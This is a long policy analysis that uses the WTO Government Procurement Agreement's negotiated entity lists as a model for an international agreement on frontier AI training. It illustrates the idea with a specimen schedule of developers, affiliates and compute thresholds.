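# The WTO Government Procurement Agreement as a Model for an International Agreement on Frontier AI Training

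## The procurement agreement and the question it raises for AI

The Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA) is a treaty within the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers most of the rules of international trade. It is plurilateral, meaning that it binds only the WTO members that choose to join, called parties. The parties promise not to discriminate against one another's suppliers when certain public bodies make purchases above certain values. Each party lists the ministries, agencies, regional governments and public enterprises whose purchasing it will open to the other parties' suppliers, and negotiates the list with those parties. Governments outside the agreement can attend its committee as observers. Observers take on no obligations and have no part in the committee's decisions, but they can negotiate terms and join later.

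Someone designing an international agreement on training the most capable AI models might want an arrangement like the GPA's. Only a few countries are home to companies that train such models, so a small group of governments could begin, each naming the developers it would be responsible for. Others could join when they were ready or when they had a developer of their own. However, the GPA's lists consist of public bodies, which governments can usually instruct, while most leading AI developers are private companies. No published proposal for an AI agreement appears to use the GPA as its template, so the comparison is an analysis of a possible design.

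### What the parties promise one another

Ordinary WTO rules restrict discrimination between foreign and domestic goods and services, but they do not cover government purchasing, as WTO Plurilaterals' *Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)* explains. So a health ministry that buys only from domestic firms breaks no general trade rule. The GPA fills this gap for governments that choose to join it.

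Suppose a ministry on a party's list needs new computers. If the contract is worth more than the threshold, the minimum value at which the agreement applies, the ministry must publish a notice of the opportunity, and firms from any other party can bid. Thresholds vary with the kind of body and the kind of contract, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, a US government publication for exporters. The Congressional Research Service's *WTO Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)* (2022) sets out the ministry's duties to foreign bidders. It must treat their bids no less favourably than domestic ones, and it cannot prefer one party's firms to another's. It also cannot ask for an "offset", such as a promise to use local materials or to license technology in return for the contract. The ministry's government must publish its procurement rules, collect statistics on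 covered contracts and, if another party asks, supply the information needed to judge whether a purchase was fair.

The GPA leaves governments free to favour any supplier they like when a contract falls below the threshold or the buyer is not a listed body. Governments can also invoke exceptions for arms purchases and for procurement indispensable to national security, and parties write further exclusions into their own commitments. The United States, for instance, excludes contracts reserved for small and minority-owned businesses.

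The WTO estimates that the agreement covers $1.7 trillion a year in contracts open to foreign bids. But the Congressional Research Service warns that poor data make it hard to tell how much governments buy from other parties' suppliers. The evidence that the GPA has formally opened markets is therefore much better than the evidence of how much trade has followed.

Parties trade these commitments reciprocally, each making its offer conditional on comparable offers from the others. The offers need not be equal; the United States, for example, has generally sought similar opportunities abroad without requiring other parties to open the same dollar value of contracts. An AI agreement would need at least that much flexibility, since one government might list five developers and another none.

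### From the 1979 code to the present membership

The first version of the agreement came out of the Tokyo Round, trade negotiations held from 1973 to 1979 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor. Earlier rounds had dealt mainly with tariffs, but in this one negotiators also wrote codes on other trade barriers, including a Government Procurement Code that took effect in 1981. Its signatories negotiated a successor alongside the talks that created the WTO. They signed it in April 1994, and it took effect in 1996. The new agreement covered more public bodies and added services and construction.

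The signatories had also agreed to reopen negotiations three years after that. The talks lasted more than a decade. The parties adopted a revised text on 30 March 2012, but it could take effect only once two-thirds of them had accepted it, according to *Government Procurement Agreement* by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). They reached that threshold in 2014. In the revised text, the parties again promised to negotiate within three years, but they have not kept that promise. Eighteen years passed between the 1994 text and its revision, and an agreement on AI training could hardly wait that long for a revision.

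Membership has grown slowly too. The Congressional Research Service counted 23 members in 1996 and 48 in June 2022, taking each EU country separately. USTR's *WTO Government Procurement Agreement*, which treats the EU as a single party, lists 21 parties. North Macedonia's entry in 2023 added one to each count. Nobody joined in 2025, as Jean Heilman Grier reported that December in Djaghe's *WTO procurement agreement modest developments in 2025*. At the end of that year, the GPA had 22 parties covering 49 WTO members, and 38 observers, including two new ones, Guatemala and Barbados. Albania and Costa Rica were the closest to joining, but objections from one or two existing parties were delaying each of them.

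China, one of the governments still outside the GPA, committed to seek membership when it joined the WTO in 2001 and is still negotiating. It made its most recent full offer in 2019. In September 2025 it said it would stop asking for the special treatment that WTO rules allow developing countries, and Djaghe describes those requests as one of the obstacles to its accession. The GPA can work without China because its parties still gain access to one another's contracts. An agreement on frontier AI that went two decades without China would lack one of the two countries it most needed.

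The United States is a party to the GPA, but in April 2025 a trade policy report to President Trump recommended that the country "modify or renegotiate the GPA, and if unsuccessful, withdraw". According to Djaghe, one complaint was that some parties also admit bidders from countries that have joined no such agreement, so American firms have to compete for access that was meant to be preferential. *Trump signs order to remove Canadian goods from federal procurement* (Malone, 2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 Trump ordered the federal agencies that oversee procurement to remove all products of Canadian origin. Canada is also a party, so where the order affects purchases covered by the GPA, it conflicts with the agreement's central promise unless an exception applies. None of the press releases that USTR issued up to 19 November 2026 announces a US withdrawal. The agreement is still in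 force, but it has not stopped its largest member from excluding another party's goods.

### Frontier training runs and who conducts them

A training run is the process that produces an AI model. The model begins as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Computers feed it text, images or other data, measure how far its output differs from a target, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat these steps, usually for weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further, for example on human feedback or on problems whose answers a computer can check. A frontier training run is one meant to produce a model at or near the highest capability of its time.

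The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Papers on AI often abbreviate these as FLOP, for floating-point operations. For a standard language model, the compute of the main training stage is roughly

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens of training data),

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the round figure of 10^26. (Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those only the active ones count.) Developers choose both numbers before they start, so they can estimate the compute in advance. A rule that asked them to report a large run before it began would therefore be workable, at least for the main stage.

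Most of these runs take place in the United States and China. What counts as *frontier* changes, but the leading developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. All of these are companies rather than government departments. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, agrees that frontier development is mainly confined to two countries, but argues that other countries together have substantial computing infrastructure and most of the world's top researchers. If some of them pooled these resources, a country that had joined an AI agreement as an observer could then have a developer to list.

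### What an AI agreement might require

The lightest obligation would be for a developer to notify its government, or some common body, before starting a training run above a given size. Governments could go further by attaching safety conditions, such as protecting the finished model from theft or testing for dangerous abilities at set points during training. They could require evaluation by testers who do not work for the developer. Or they could forbid runs above a certain size.

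Much of the recent writing concerns limits on AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap training compute and prohibit some kinds of AI research. Because the two sides do not trust each other, the coalition would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. According to the paper, the proposal was technically sufficient for the AI of late 2025, but advances in AI would probably weaken it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a similar cap and asks when governments should relax it. Finke notes that even a cap below the compute developers commonly use would not halt progress, since better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

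Other proposals are less restrictive or take a different approach. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field, cites a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers coordinate pauses based on evaluations, a plan for a framework convention on AI, and a plan for a multinational consortium that would build advanced AI itself.

The GPA suits some of these obligations better than others. Its parties promise to follow a certain procedure when their listed bodies buy, not to buy less. Notification, safety conditions and outside evaluation similarly let a developer train its model, provided that it does so in the agreed way. A cap restricts the training itself, which makes absent countries a much bigger problem for the members. A country that joins a procedural agreement ten years late has gone without some safeguards in the meantime, but a country that joins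 a cap ten years late may have used those years to overtake everyone who joined on time. Finke assumes that American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and treats an outsider's chance of building more advanced AI than the members as a likely reason for ending such an agreement.

The rest of this analysis therefore assumes an agreement in the middle of the range. Governments would require the developers on their lists to give notice of training runs above a threshold, meet agreed safety conditions and admit outside evaluators. The analysis considers a limit on training only where it would change the answer. Safety conditions and limits can overlap, because a condition that nobody yet knows how to meet acts as a limit until somebody does. People who think the next generation of models is too dangerous to train will find such an agreement too weak, and nothing in the GPA's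 design answers that objection.

### What the design would borrow, and where it departs

The feature of the GPA most worth borrowing is its lists of covered entities. Each party sets out its entities in annexes that the other parties have negotiated and can read, rather than interpreting a general definition for itself. An AI agreement would list covered developers in the same way. It would also borrow the GPA's observer status. The WTO requires a government to become an observer, by written notice, before it can attend the committee meetings that discuss its accession, meaning its entry on negotiated terms. Governments could also join the AI agreement at different dates, as they have with the GPA, which took effect with its first members in 1996 and which Australia joined in 2019.

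Writers on AI agreements have mostly looked elsewhere for models. Finke surveys arms control and environmental treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Paris Agreement on climate change. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also draws on the NPT, as well as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The closest proposal from trade law is Tech Policy Press' *Why free trade agreements are the best bet in the absence of multilateral forums for governing AI*, which would put AI rules into free trade agreements. Such agreements can bind a small group of countries, as the GPA does, but the article addresses AI product regulations that conflict across borders and does not involve lists of developers.

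An AI agreement would differ most from the GPA in how much control governments have over the listed bodies. Parties to the GPA list an entity because they control or influence what it buys. Article XIX of the revised agreement makes this explicit by allowing a party to withdraw an entity once government control or influence over its covered purchases has effectively ended, as may happen when a state sells a utility to private investors. Government control can be weak even over public bodies. Djaghe reports that when the United States complained in 2025 that Ontario had banned American suppliers from its procurement, Canada replied that provinces have exclusive authority over their own purchasing and that it would pass the complaint on.

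A private AI developer is in roughly the same position as a privatised utility. Its government does not own it or appoint its managers, and in most cases could not simply order it to delay a training run. Some developers' voluntary pledges do not change this, because no state is responsible for keeping them. A government that put such a company on its list would be making other governments a promise it could keep only through a licensing law, a contract, or the company's consent.

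## How the procurement agreement lists the bodies it binds

The GPA lists the ministries, agencies and public companies it binds instead of defining what a public body is. Under Article II of the revised agreement, the rules apply to purchases by a "procuring entity", meaning any body that a party has entered in its first three annexes. The English text is in Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst inzake overheidsopdrachten*, a Dutch official publication. The annexes of all the parties together form Appendix I, which fills nearly 390 pages in the WTO's *Adoption of the Results of the Negotiations under Article XXIV:7* (2012). The European Union's entries take up some 175 of those pages, while the agreement itself fills about 30.

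Each party completes seven annexes. The schedule that the United States agreed to in 2012 shows what goes into them.

| Annex | Subject | What the United States entered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Central government entities | 89 federal bodies, such as the Department of Education and the National Science Foundation |
| 2 | Sub-central government entities | Agencies of 37 states |
| 3 | Other entities | Ten entries, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Port of Baltimore |
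| 4 | Goods | All goods that the listed bodies buy, with exceptions noted elsewhere |
| 5 | Services | All services except transport, research and development, and a few others |
| 6 | Construction services | All construction except dredging |
| 7 | General notes | Exclusions that apply across the schedule, such as contracts reserved for small businesses |

A party does not have to list every body of a given kind. Annex 2 of the United States' schedule lists 37 states, some of them only for a central purchasing office, and leaves out the other 13, including Ohio and Virginia. The United States could therefore join without first persuading every state government.

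Annex 3 lists the bodies that do not fit in the first two annexes. According to *The Definition of 'Covered Entities' under the GPA* (Lian, 2024), most of its entries are state-owned enterprises and utilities, and governments have found it the hardest annex to agree on because these bodies' relationship to the state varies by country. One unusual American entry is the Rural Utilities Service, which finances power and telecommunications projects that others carry out. The United States promises only that the agency will not make buying American a condition of its financing, and makes no promise about what the borrowers choose to buy. A government that listed a private AI developer could make a similarly limited promise, for instance about the conditions it attaches to public funds or computing power.

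### When the agreement covers a purchase

The GPA applies to a purchase only if the buyer, the thing bought and the value all qualify and no exception removes it. The parties express their thresholds in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit of account of the International Monetary Fund whose value follows a basket of currencies. Governments then convert them into their own money. The US figures for 2026 and 2027 took effect on 1 January 2026 under USTR's *Procurement Thresholds for Implementation of the Trade Agreements Act of 1979* (2026), and PolicyRisk's *New Dollar Limits Hit Government Buying Rules in 2026* (2026) summarises them. For goods and services the threshold is $174,000 for federal bodies, $474,000 for states and $535,000 for other entities. For construction it is $6,683,000 at every level. (The 2012 schedule sets a lower figure of $250,000 for some Annex 3 bodies, including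 the Tennessee Valley Authority.)

Suppose that in 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants to buy computers for $200,000. The EPA is listed in Annex 1, so it is a covered buyer. Annex 4 covers all goods unless the schedule excludes them, and the schedule does not exclude computers for the EPA. The price is above the $174,000 threshold. Article II excludes goods bought for resale or for making products for sale, but the agency will use the computers itself. Unless the agency has reserved the contract for small businesses or a national security exception applies, the GPA requires the EPA to open the contract to the other parties' firms.

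A change in any of these facts can take the purchase outside the agreement. At $150,000, it would fall below the threshold. If the Texas Comptroller's office bought the same computers for $200,000, the higher state threshold would exclude them. If an Ohio agency bought them, the agreement would not cover the purchase at any price. If the EPA spent its $200,000 on a research study instead, Annex 5 would exclude it as research and development. A new laboratory costing $6 million would fall below the construction threshold. Coverage can also depend on the bidder, since parties close some purchases to firms from particular countries.

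Article II also governs how officials estimate a contract's value, because they could otherwise divide one to keep it below the threshold. They may not split a purchase, or choose a valuation method, in order to avoid the agreement. They must count the maximum value over the contract's whole life, including fees and any options to buy more. When one need leads to a series of contracts, they add up the value of a year's worth. For a lease with no end date, they multiply the monthly payment by 48, so renting equipment at $4,000 a month counts as $192,000 and exceeds the federal threshold. A compute threshold for AI would need similar rules, because a developer can also divide a training run into stages.

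The dollar figures change about every two years under formulas in the trade agreements (Federal Register, 2026), so nobody has to renegotiate the treaty to update them. The changes are usually small. USTR (2023), for example, had set the construction threshold at $6,708,000 for 2024 and 2025. But the formulas adjust only for exchange rates. They do not determine whether 130,000 SDRs is still the right size of contract to open to foreign bidders. For AI, deciding whether a threshold is still right would be harder than keeping it current.

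### Why the negotiators chose lists

The preference for lists is older than the GPA. In the 1960s and 1970s, members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, discussed opening public purchasing to one another. Lian reports that they favoured listing every purchasing agency because their constitutions organised government so differently that they would have struggled to agree on a common definition. The OECD also suggested a general definition, but the later agreements dropped it and kept the lists.

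The Tokyo Round code applied only to purchases of goods by the central government bodies that each signatory had offered in bargaining. When the negotiators of the 1994 agreement extended coverage to regional governments and public enterprises, they again avoided debating what government procurement was. Each government decided what it wanted to cover, and a working group sorted the entries into categories. Lists also suited reciprocal bargaining, since each side could see which bodies the other was offering.

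The parties still fill in the annexes differently. Korea names 25 entities in its Annex 3, and Canada names ten federal enterprises, including its postal service and mint. Japan lists 47 prefectures and 19 large cities in Annex 2, and its Annex 3 includes Japan Tobacco and the telephone company NTT. The state and private shareholders each owned part of both companies when Japan agreed to this schedule in 2012, so the GPA's lists can include partly private companies.

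The European Union relies much more on description. Its Annex 3 covers all public authorities and public undertakings that fall under the EU law on purchasing by utilities, Lian notes, and several neighbouring countries do something similar. Liechtenstein's schedule, for example, counts a company as a public undertaking if public authorities can exercise a "dominant influence" over it through ownership, financial participation or the rules that govern it. The schedule presumes such influence if the authorities hold most of the capital, control most of the votes or can appoint more than half of the board. A new electricity company that meets this test comes under the agreement without anyone adding its name to the schedule.

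The two approaches differ in degree. Iceland gives a description and then an "indicative" list of bodies that fit it, so a body can be covered even if the list omits it. The United States names its federal departments but also covers the agencies subordinate to them, unless its schedule specifies otherwise. Korea is stricter, and the GPA does not apply to a Korean body with its own legal personality unless Korea has listed it. How a schedule treats these offshoots can decide a case. It would matter for AI too, since a developer can set up a subsidiary or a joint venture more easily than a government can set up a ministry.

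### Purchases by bodies outside the lists

Korea's rule about separate legal persons follows a dispute over Inchon International Airport. Korea had listed its transport ministry in Annex 1. According to METI, Japan's trade ministry, under a 1991 Korean law a group within that ministry was first responsible for the new airport, but the minister was expected to appoint someone else to run the project. By February 1999 the work had passed to the Korea Airports Authority, then to the Korea Airport Construction Authority and finally to the Inchon International Airport Corporation. None of the three appeared on Korea's lists.

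In 1999, the WTO's *Korea* recounts, the United States complained about the qualifications these bodies required for bidding as a main contractor, their requirements about domestic partners and the lack of a procedure for challenging contract awards. It argued that the airport bodies came within the list of central government entities, and in particular that the ministry controlled them.

The WTO panel found for Korea in *Korea* (2000). It accepted that a party's commitments could cover a body missing from its list, but only if that body was legally part of a listed body or acting on its behalf. Control by the ministry was not enough. The airport authority was a separate legal person with its own by-laws, managers and staff. It advertised and signed contracts in its own name and paid for part of the project with its own money. The panel did not think the ministry's supervision of the work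 made the authority part of the ministry.

The United States also pointed to an answer Korea gave in 1991, during the negotiations, which suggested that the ministry was in charge. The panel thought the answer incomplete, but held that the United States had had years to check before the agreement was signed in 1994. Korea's 2012 schedule removes the doubt with a note that procurement for airports "is not covered under this Agreement".

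An earlier case had the opposite outcome. The National Science Foundation, a listed US agency, had hired a private company to support its research in Antarctica. The company needed a sonar system to map the seabed from a research ship, and the agency required it to buy an American one. The European Community complained under the Tokyo Round code. The United States replied that the agency was buying a service, which the code did not cover, and that the sonar was the company's own purchase.

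In 1992 a panel rejected this defence. It looked at where the money came from, who would use the system, who would own it and who approved the choice of supplier, and found that the government had a controlling influence over the purchase. It therefore treated the sonar as government procurement even though a private company was the buyer. But the signatories never adopted the report, so it did not settle the dispute or bind anyone in later ones. Article II of the revised GPA now deals with part of the problem. If a listed body tells an unlisted one to buy in a particular way during a covered purchase, the ban on discrimination applies to those instructions.

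The two panels were answering different questions. In the sonar case a listed agency was plainly involved, and the panel had to decide whose purchase it was. In the airport case no listed body was awarding the contracts. Still, the cases show how much can depend on how a government arranges a project. A government remained answerable for a contractor it directed closely, but not for a public corporation to which it had handed over the whole project. Both arrangements would arise under an AI agreement. A listed developer might pay another company to train a model for it, or it might move its training to an affiliate that no government had listed. The agreement would still cover the first under the sonar panel's reasoning, but the second might well fall outside the agreement under the airport panel's reasoning.

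### Lian's case for a definition

Lian regards the Korean dispute as a symptom of a wider problem and argues that the GPA should replace its lists with a general definition of a covered entity. Lian objects partly because governments bargain separately over each level of government and each sector. A party that offers little access to its railways cannot make up for it with extra access to its airports, so potential deals fall through. The EU describes its utilities broadly, but Japan, Korea and the United States have not done the same, and the EU has withheld parts of its own coverage from them.

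Parties often open more of their procurement in other trade agreements than under the GPA. In their bilateral agreement, the EU gives Singapore access to nearly 200 central bodies that it withholds under the GPA, and Singapore lists 54 entities, compared with 23 under the GPA. Lian thinks that bargaining over which bodies to list favours governments with more trading power and makes accession harder for countries with many state-owned companies. Delisting a body can take many years, which gives a government a reason to leave doubtful cases off its list.

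Under the proposal, the GPA would cover every publicly controlled body unless a party proved that the body competes with commercial firms under normal market conditions. The reasoning is that a ministry can favour a worse domestic supplier at the taxpayer's expense, but a state-owned company that has to compete for customers loses money if it does the same, so other governments have less need to police its purchases.

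Earlier writers had looked at the same two factors, control and competition. Skye Mathieson suggested measuring competition by the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of all firms' squared market shares. A market divided equally among four firms scores 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Lian objects that the index describes the whole market and cannot show whether a particular company will let politics influence its purchases. The criticism is fair, but it also suggests how hard it would be to agree on what counts as proof of normal competition.

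Japan already has something like Lian's exemption. The GPA does not apply to contracts that one group of bodies in Japan's Annex 3 awards for everyday profit-making activities "exposed to competitive forces in markets". Japan adds that it may not use this exemption to get around the agreement. The test applies to an activity rather than a whole company, and only to bodies that Japan has chosen to list, so a party can have a competition test without a general definition.

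A definition would probably not remove the gaps that trouble Lian most. The EU describes its entities in general terms but still has a long list of exclusions for particular countries, because it wants better access in return. Under a shared definition, governments could still use exclusions to protect a sector. The stronger argument for Lian's proposal is that it would cover new bodies automatically and make a government justify leaving one out.

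Other WTO rules also give some reason to doubt that a definition would bring certainty. The agreement on subsidies applies to payments by any "public body", and members have repeatedly litigated what those words mean. The United States argued that majority state ownership was enough, and the WTO's Appellate Body disagreed. In a case about a Korean export bank, a panel treated government control as decisive and rejected Korea's argument that the bank was acting commercially. WTO members must also report their state trading enterprises, but they never settled on a clear definition of one, and Lian writes that many probably went unreported for long periods. Lian takes this as a reason to write better definitions, but it is at least as good a reason to list bodies by name, since a government that has listed a company cannot later say it was unsure whether the company qualified.

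A supplier can read a list without knowing any constitutional law, and a government knows which bodies it has agreed to be responsible for. Most importantly, countries can agree on the names while disagreeing about the principle for choosing them. Governments negotiating about AI would probably not agree on what makes a developer "frontier", or on how dangerous its models are, but they might well agree on five or ten companies that any sensible agreement would have to include. Compiling the lists has taken a lot of work in procurement, but with so few names this would be a minor objection.

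For AI, the greater danger is a developer that the agreement does not yet name. Lian's test could not be used to identify it, because most leading developers are private. The presumption would not apply to them, and if it did, they could rebut it by pointing to their competitors. But an AI agreement could assign the burden of proof in the same way. Governments might list the known developers by name and presume that any other company in their territory is covered once it trains a model above some threshold, unless its government shows why it should not be.

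## What a list of AI developers would have to say

An AI schedule would name far fewer bodies than the GPA's annexes, but it would need more detail on each, because a company can rent computers abroad, merge with a rival, or train a model in secret. The example below shows what one government might enter. The country, Arvania, and the companies, Tarn and Osprey, are invented.

| Part | Specimen entry for Arvania (illustration only) |
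|---|---|
| 1. Named developers | Tarn Models Ltd; Osprey AI plc |
| 2. Affiliates | Any company, in any country, that controls a named developer, that a named developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner. Control means most of the votes, the power to appoint most of the board, or a contractual right to direct training |
| 3. Covered activities | Training an AI model, from the main stage to the last round of fine-tuning, whether the developer does the work or pays another company to do it, and whether or not it plans to release the model |
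| 4. Threshold | 10^25 operations for any one model, counting every stage, every site and any computation that generates training data |
| 5. Exceptions | Models that perform a single scientific task, such as forecasting the weather; training that Arvania's armed forces carry out themselves |

Some of this wording has legal precedents. SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier AI, also uses control to decide which companies are affiliates. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data towards a model's training compute. The Act's own compute threshold is 10^25 operations.

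The exception for the armed forces is a narrow version of the GPA's national security exception. It does not apply to a company that trains a model under a defence contract. A government that wanted to exempt such contracts would have to list the exemption in its schedule, where the other parties could see it and object.

### Five cases

Suppose a subsidiary of Tarn in another country trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Part 2 brings the subsidiary within the schedule. Without Part 2, Arvania could argue, as Korea did about its airport, that a separate company is not covered merely because a listed body controls it.

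It is less clear which government would have to act. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* discusses models trained in a government's territory or by companies headquartered there, and these criteria can point to different governments. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, so both Britain and the United States could list it. The simplest rule would be to accept both listings and make the parent company's government responsible for giving notice of a training run and the host government responsible for admitting evaluators. If the host government has not joined the agreement, the parent company's government can still give the developer orders, but it cannot send anyone into the building.

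Suppose that Osprey rents chips from four cloud companies and performs 4 × 10^24 operations in each one's data centre. Each job is well below the threshold, but Part 4 counts them together as 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so the schedule covers the run. The GPA similarly forbids a ministry to split a contract to get under its threshold. The duty to report has to fall on Osprey, because none of the providers knows the total.

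*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that approaches the problem through hardware. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to work on the same task. The last condition is useful because some training methods need much less communication between sites than others.

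Two unconnected companies can also divide a run between them. If a small firm publishes a model that took 8 × 10^24 operations to train and Osprey trains it further with 4 × 10^24, neither firm has used 10^25 operations, but the finished model took 1.2 × 10^25 in total. The specimen counts all the operations used to train a model, so it covers Osprey, provided that Osprey can find out how many the other firm used. The Scher draft largely avoids this problem by setting a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models.

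If Tarn and Osprey merge into a new company and dissolve the old ones, the schedule will name two companies that no longer exist. Arvania would need a sixth part, under which obligations pass to any company that takes over a named developer's training business. If Osprey was on another country's list, both governments would have to remain responsible until one of them listed the merged company, which could otherwise go unlisted for months.

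The sixth part should also apply to deals that are not formally mergers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection, including two of its founders, and licensed its models without buying the company. A list naming Inflection would still have been accurate after the deal, but almost useless because most of the staff had moved to Microsoft.

The specimen does not cover a new company, say Heron, that reaches the frontier before anyone has listed it. A seventh part could apply the presumption suggested earlier for unlisted companies to any company that trains a model above the threshold in Arvania, or that has its headquarters there and trains one elsewhere. Arvania would then have 30 days to add the company's name or give the other parties its reasons for leaving it out. Heron would have to report the training run before starting it, because by the end of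 the run the model would already exist.

Even this would have missed DeepSeek's R1, which surprised much of the American technology industry in January 2025. Scher and colleagues put its training compute at about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half of the specimen's threshold. The other parties should therefore be able to ask for a company to be added to the list because of what its models can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

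The remaining case is a model that Tarn trains only for its own use. Part 3 covers it because the agreement applies to training, not release. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, mainly applies to models that companies place on the EU market. This difference already matters. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

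Some American proposals do cover internal models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends that developers' regular risk reports include any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they offer to customers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the government suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (PolicyRisk).

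### Names, definitions and territory

The specimen started as a closed list and gained a general rule when Heron appeared. Governments could choose differently, and most of the options already appear in existing laws and proposals.

| How to fix coverage | What decides whether a developer is covered | Position of a new developer | Main weakness | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Its name | Outside until a government adds it | A government can delay or refuse | Korea's GPA annexes |
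| Legal definition | A general test that it applies to itself | Covered once it meets the test | Parties can interpret the test differently | SB 53 |
| Definition plus published list | The test, with a list of those that meet it | Covered at once, and named later | The test and the list can disagree | EU AI Act |
| Territorial rule | Where it trains | Covered at once | Developers can train elsewhere | Scher draft, in part |

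California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California does not publish a list of these companies. Each company decides whether it meets the definition, and the state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law.

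That works within one state, where a court can settle what the definition means. Governments in a treaty might argue about its meaning for years, and many have no domestic definition to start from. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined places with no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, and found that three-quarters of the binding instruments there did not define general-purpose AI.

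A schedule could refer to a party's own law, as the EU's GPA annex refers to EU rules on utilities, but that law might not last. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that both the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would override SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. An American schedule that defined its developers by reference to SB 53 could lose its meaning if Congress passed a compromise unrelated to the agreement. Writing the numerical thresholds into the schedule itself would be safer.

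The EU's AI Act combines a definition with a list. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model exceptionally does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation on other grounds, and it must publish a list of the models in the category.

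A treaty would do better to list companies than models, because some obligations would begin before a model exists. It would also have to specify whether listing a company creates its obligations or only records them. If listing creates them, a government can exempt a company by leaving it off the list. If the list is only a record, a developer is covered from the day it meets the test, and its government has to add any missing name. The second arrangement is stronger, and the seventh part of the specimen is a step towards it.

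The Scher draft covers developers by jurisdiction rather than by name. Each party promises not to conduct training runs above 10^24 operations and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. Parties must report runs above 10^22 operations in advance and obtain approval for them. A government's jurisdiction can extend to its own companies abroad, although people often describe this kind of rule as territorial. If the rule depended only on where the chips were, Tarn could avoid the agreement by training in a country that had not joined.

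The draft names no developers because its thresholds are low. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. Universities and small firms could do this, so no government could keep a complete list of them. At 10^25 operations, far fewer organisations qualify, so a list becomes practical.

A territorial promise would still be a useful addition to a list. A country with large data centres and no frontier developer would have no company to list in part 1, but it could promise that foreign companies training models there would follow the rules. The promise would also give it something to offer in negotiations with parties that do have developers.

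### Training compute as the threshold

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the finished model's capabilities, but nobody can predict those with confidence. Their draft limits compute instead, which a developer can estimate in advance. Compute is also easy to express as a number, but a treaty has to specify how to count it. Chips can perform more operations per second at lower precision, so the draft uses either the raw total or its equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

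The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If better methods reduce it to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. A threshold meant to cover that capability would have to fall tenfold about every two years.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan's fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule set at 10^26 could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 instead since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expected the lower figure to affect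 Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic had said "most", so its largest models might have used more, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. The reply is right that one company's efficient models do not make compute useless. But they do make 10^26 a poor choice for a treaty that might take years to negotiate.

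Lowering the threshold has drawbacks too. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argues that better-funded companies could absorb the costs more easily, so the rule might protect them from competition.

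This dispute stems from a disagreement about what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to identify the leading developers should rise as they use more compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expected this in 2024, and the FRONTIER Act would let an official increase its thresholds by regulation, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But a threshold meant to cover every model that could do a certain kind of harm should fall as methods improve, so no single number can serve both purposes for long.

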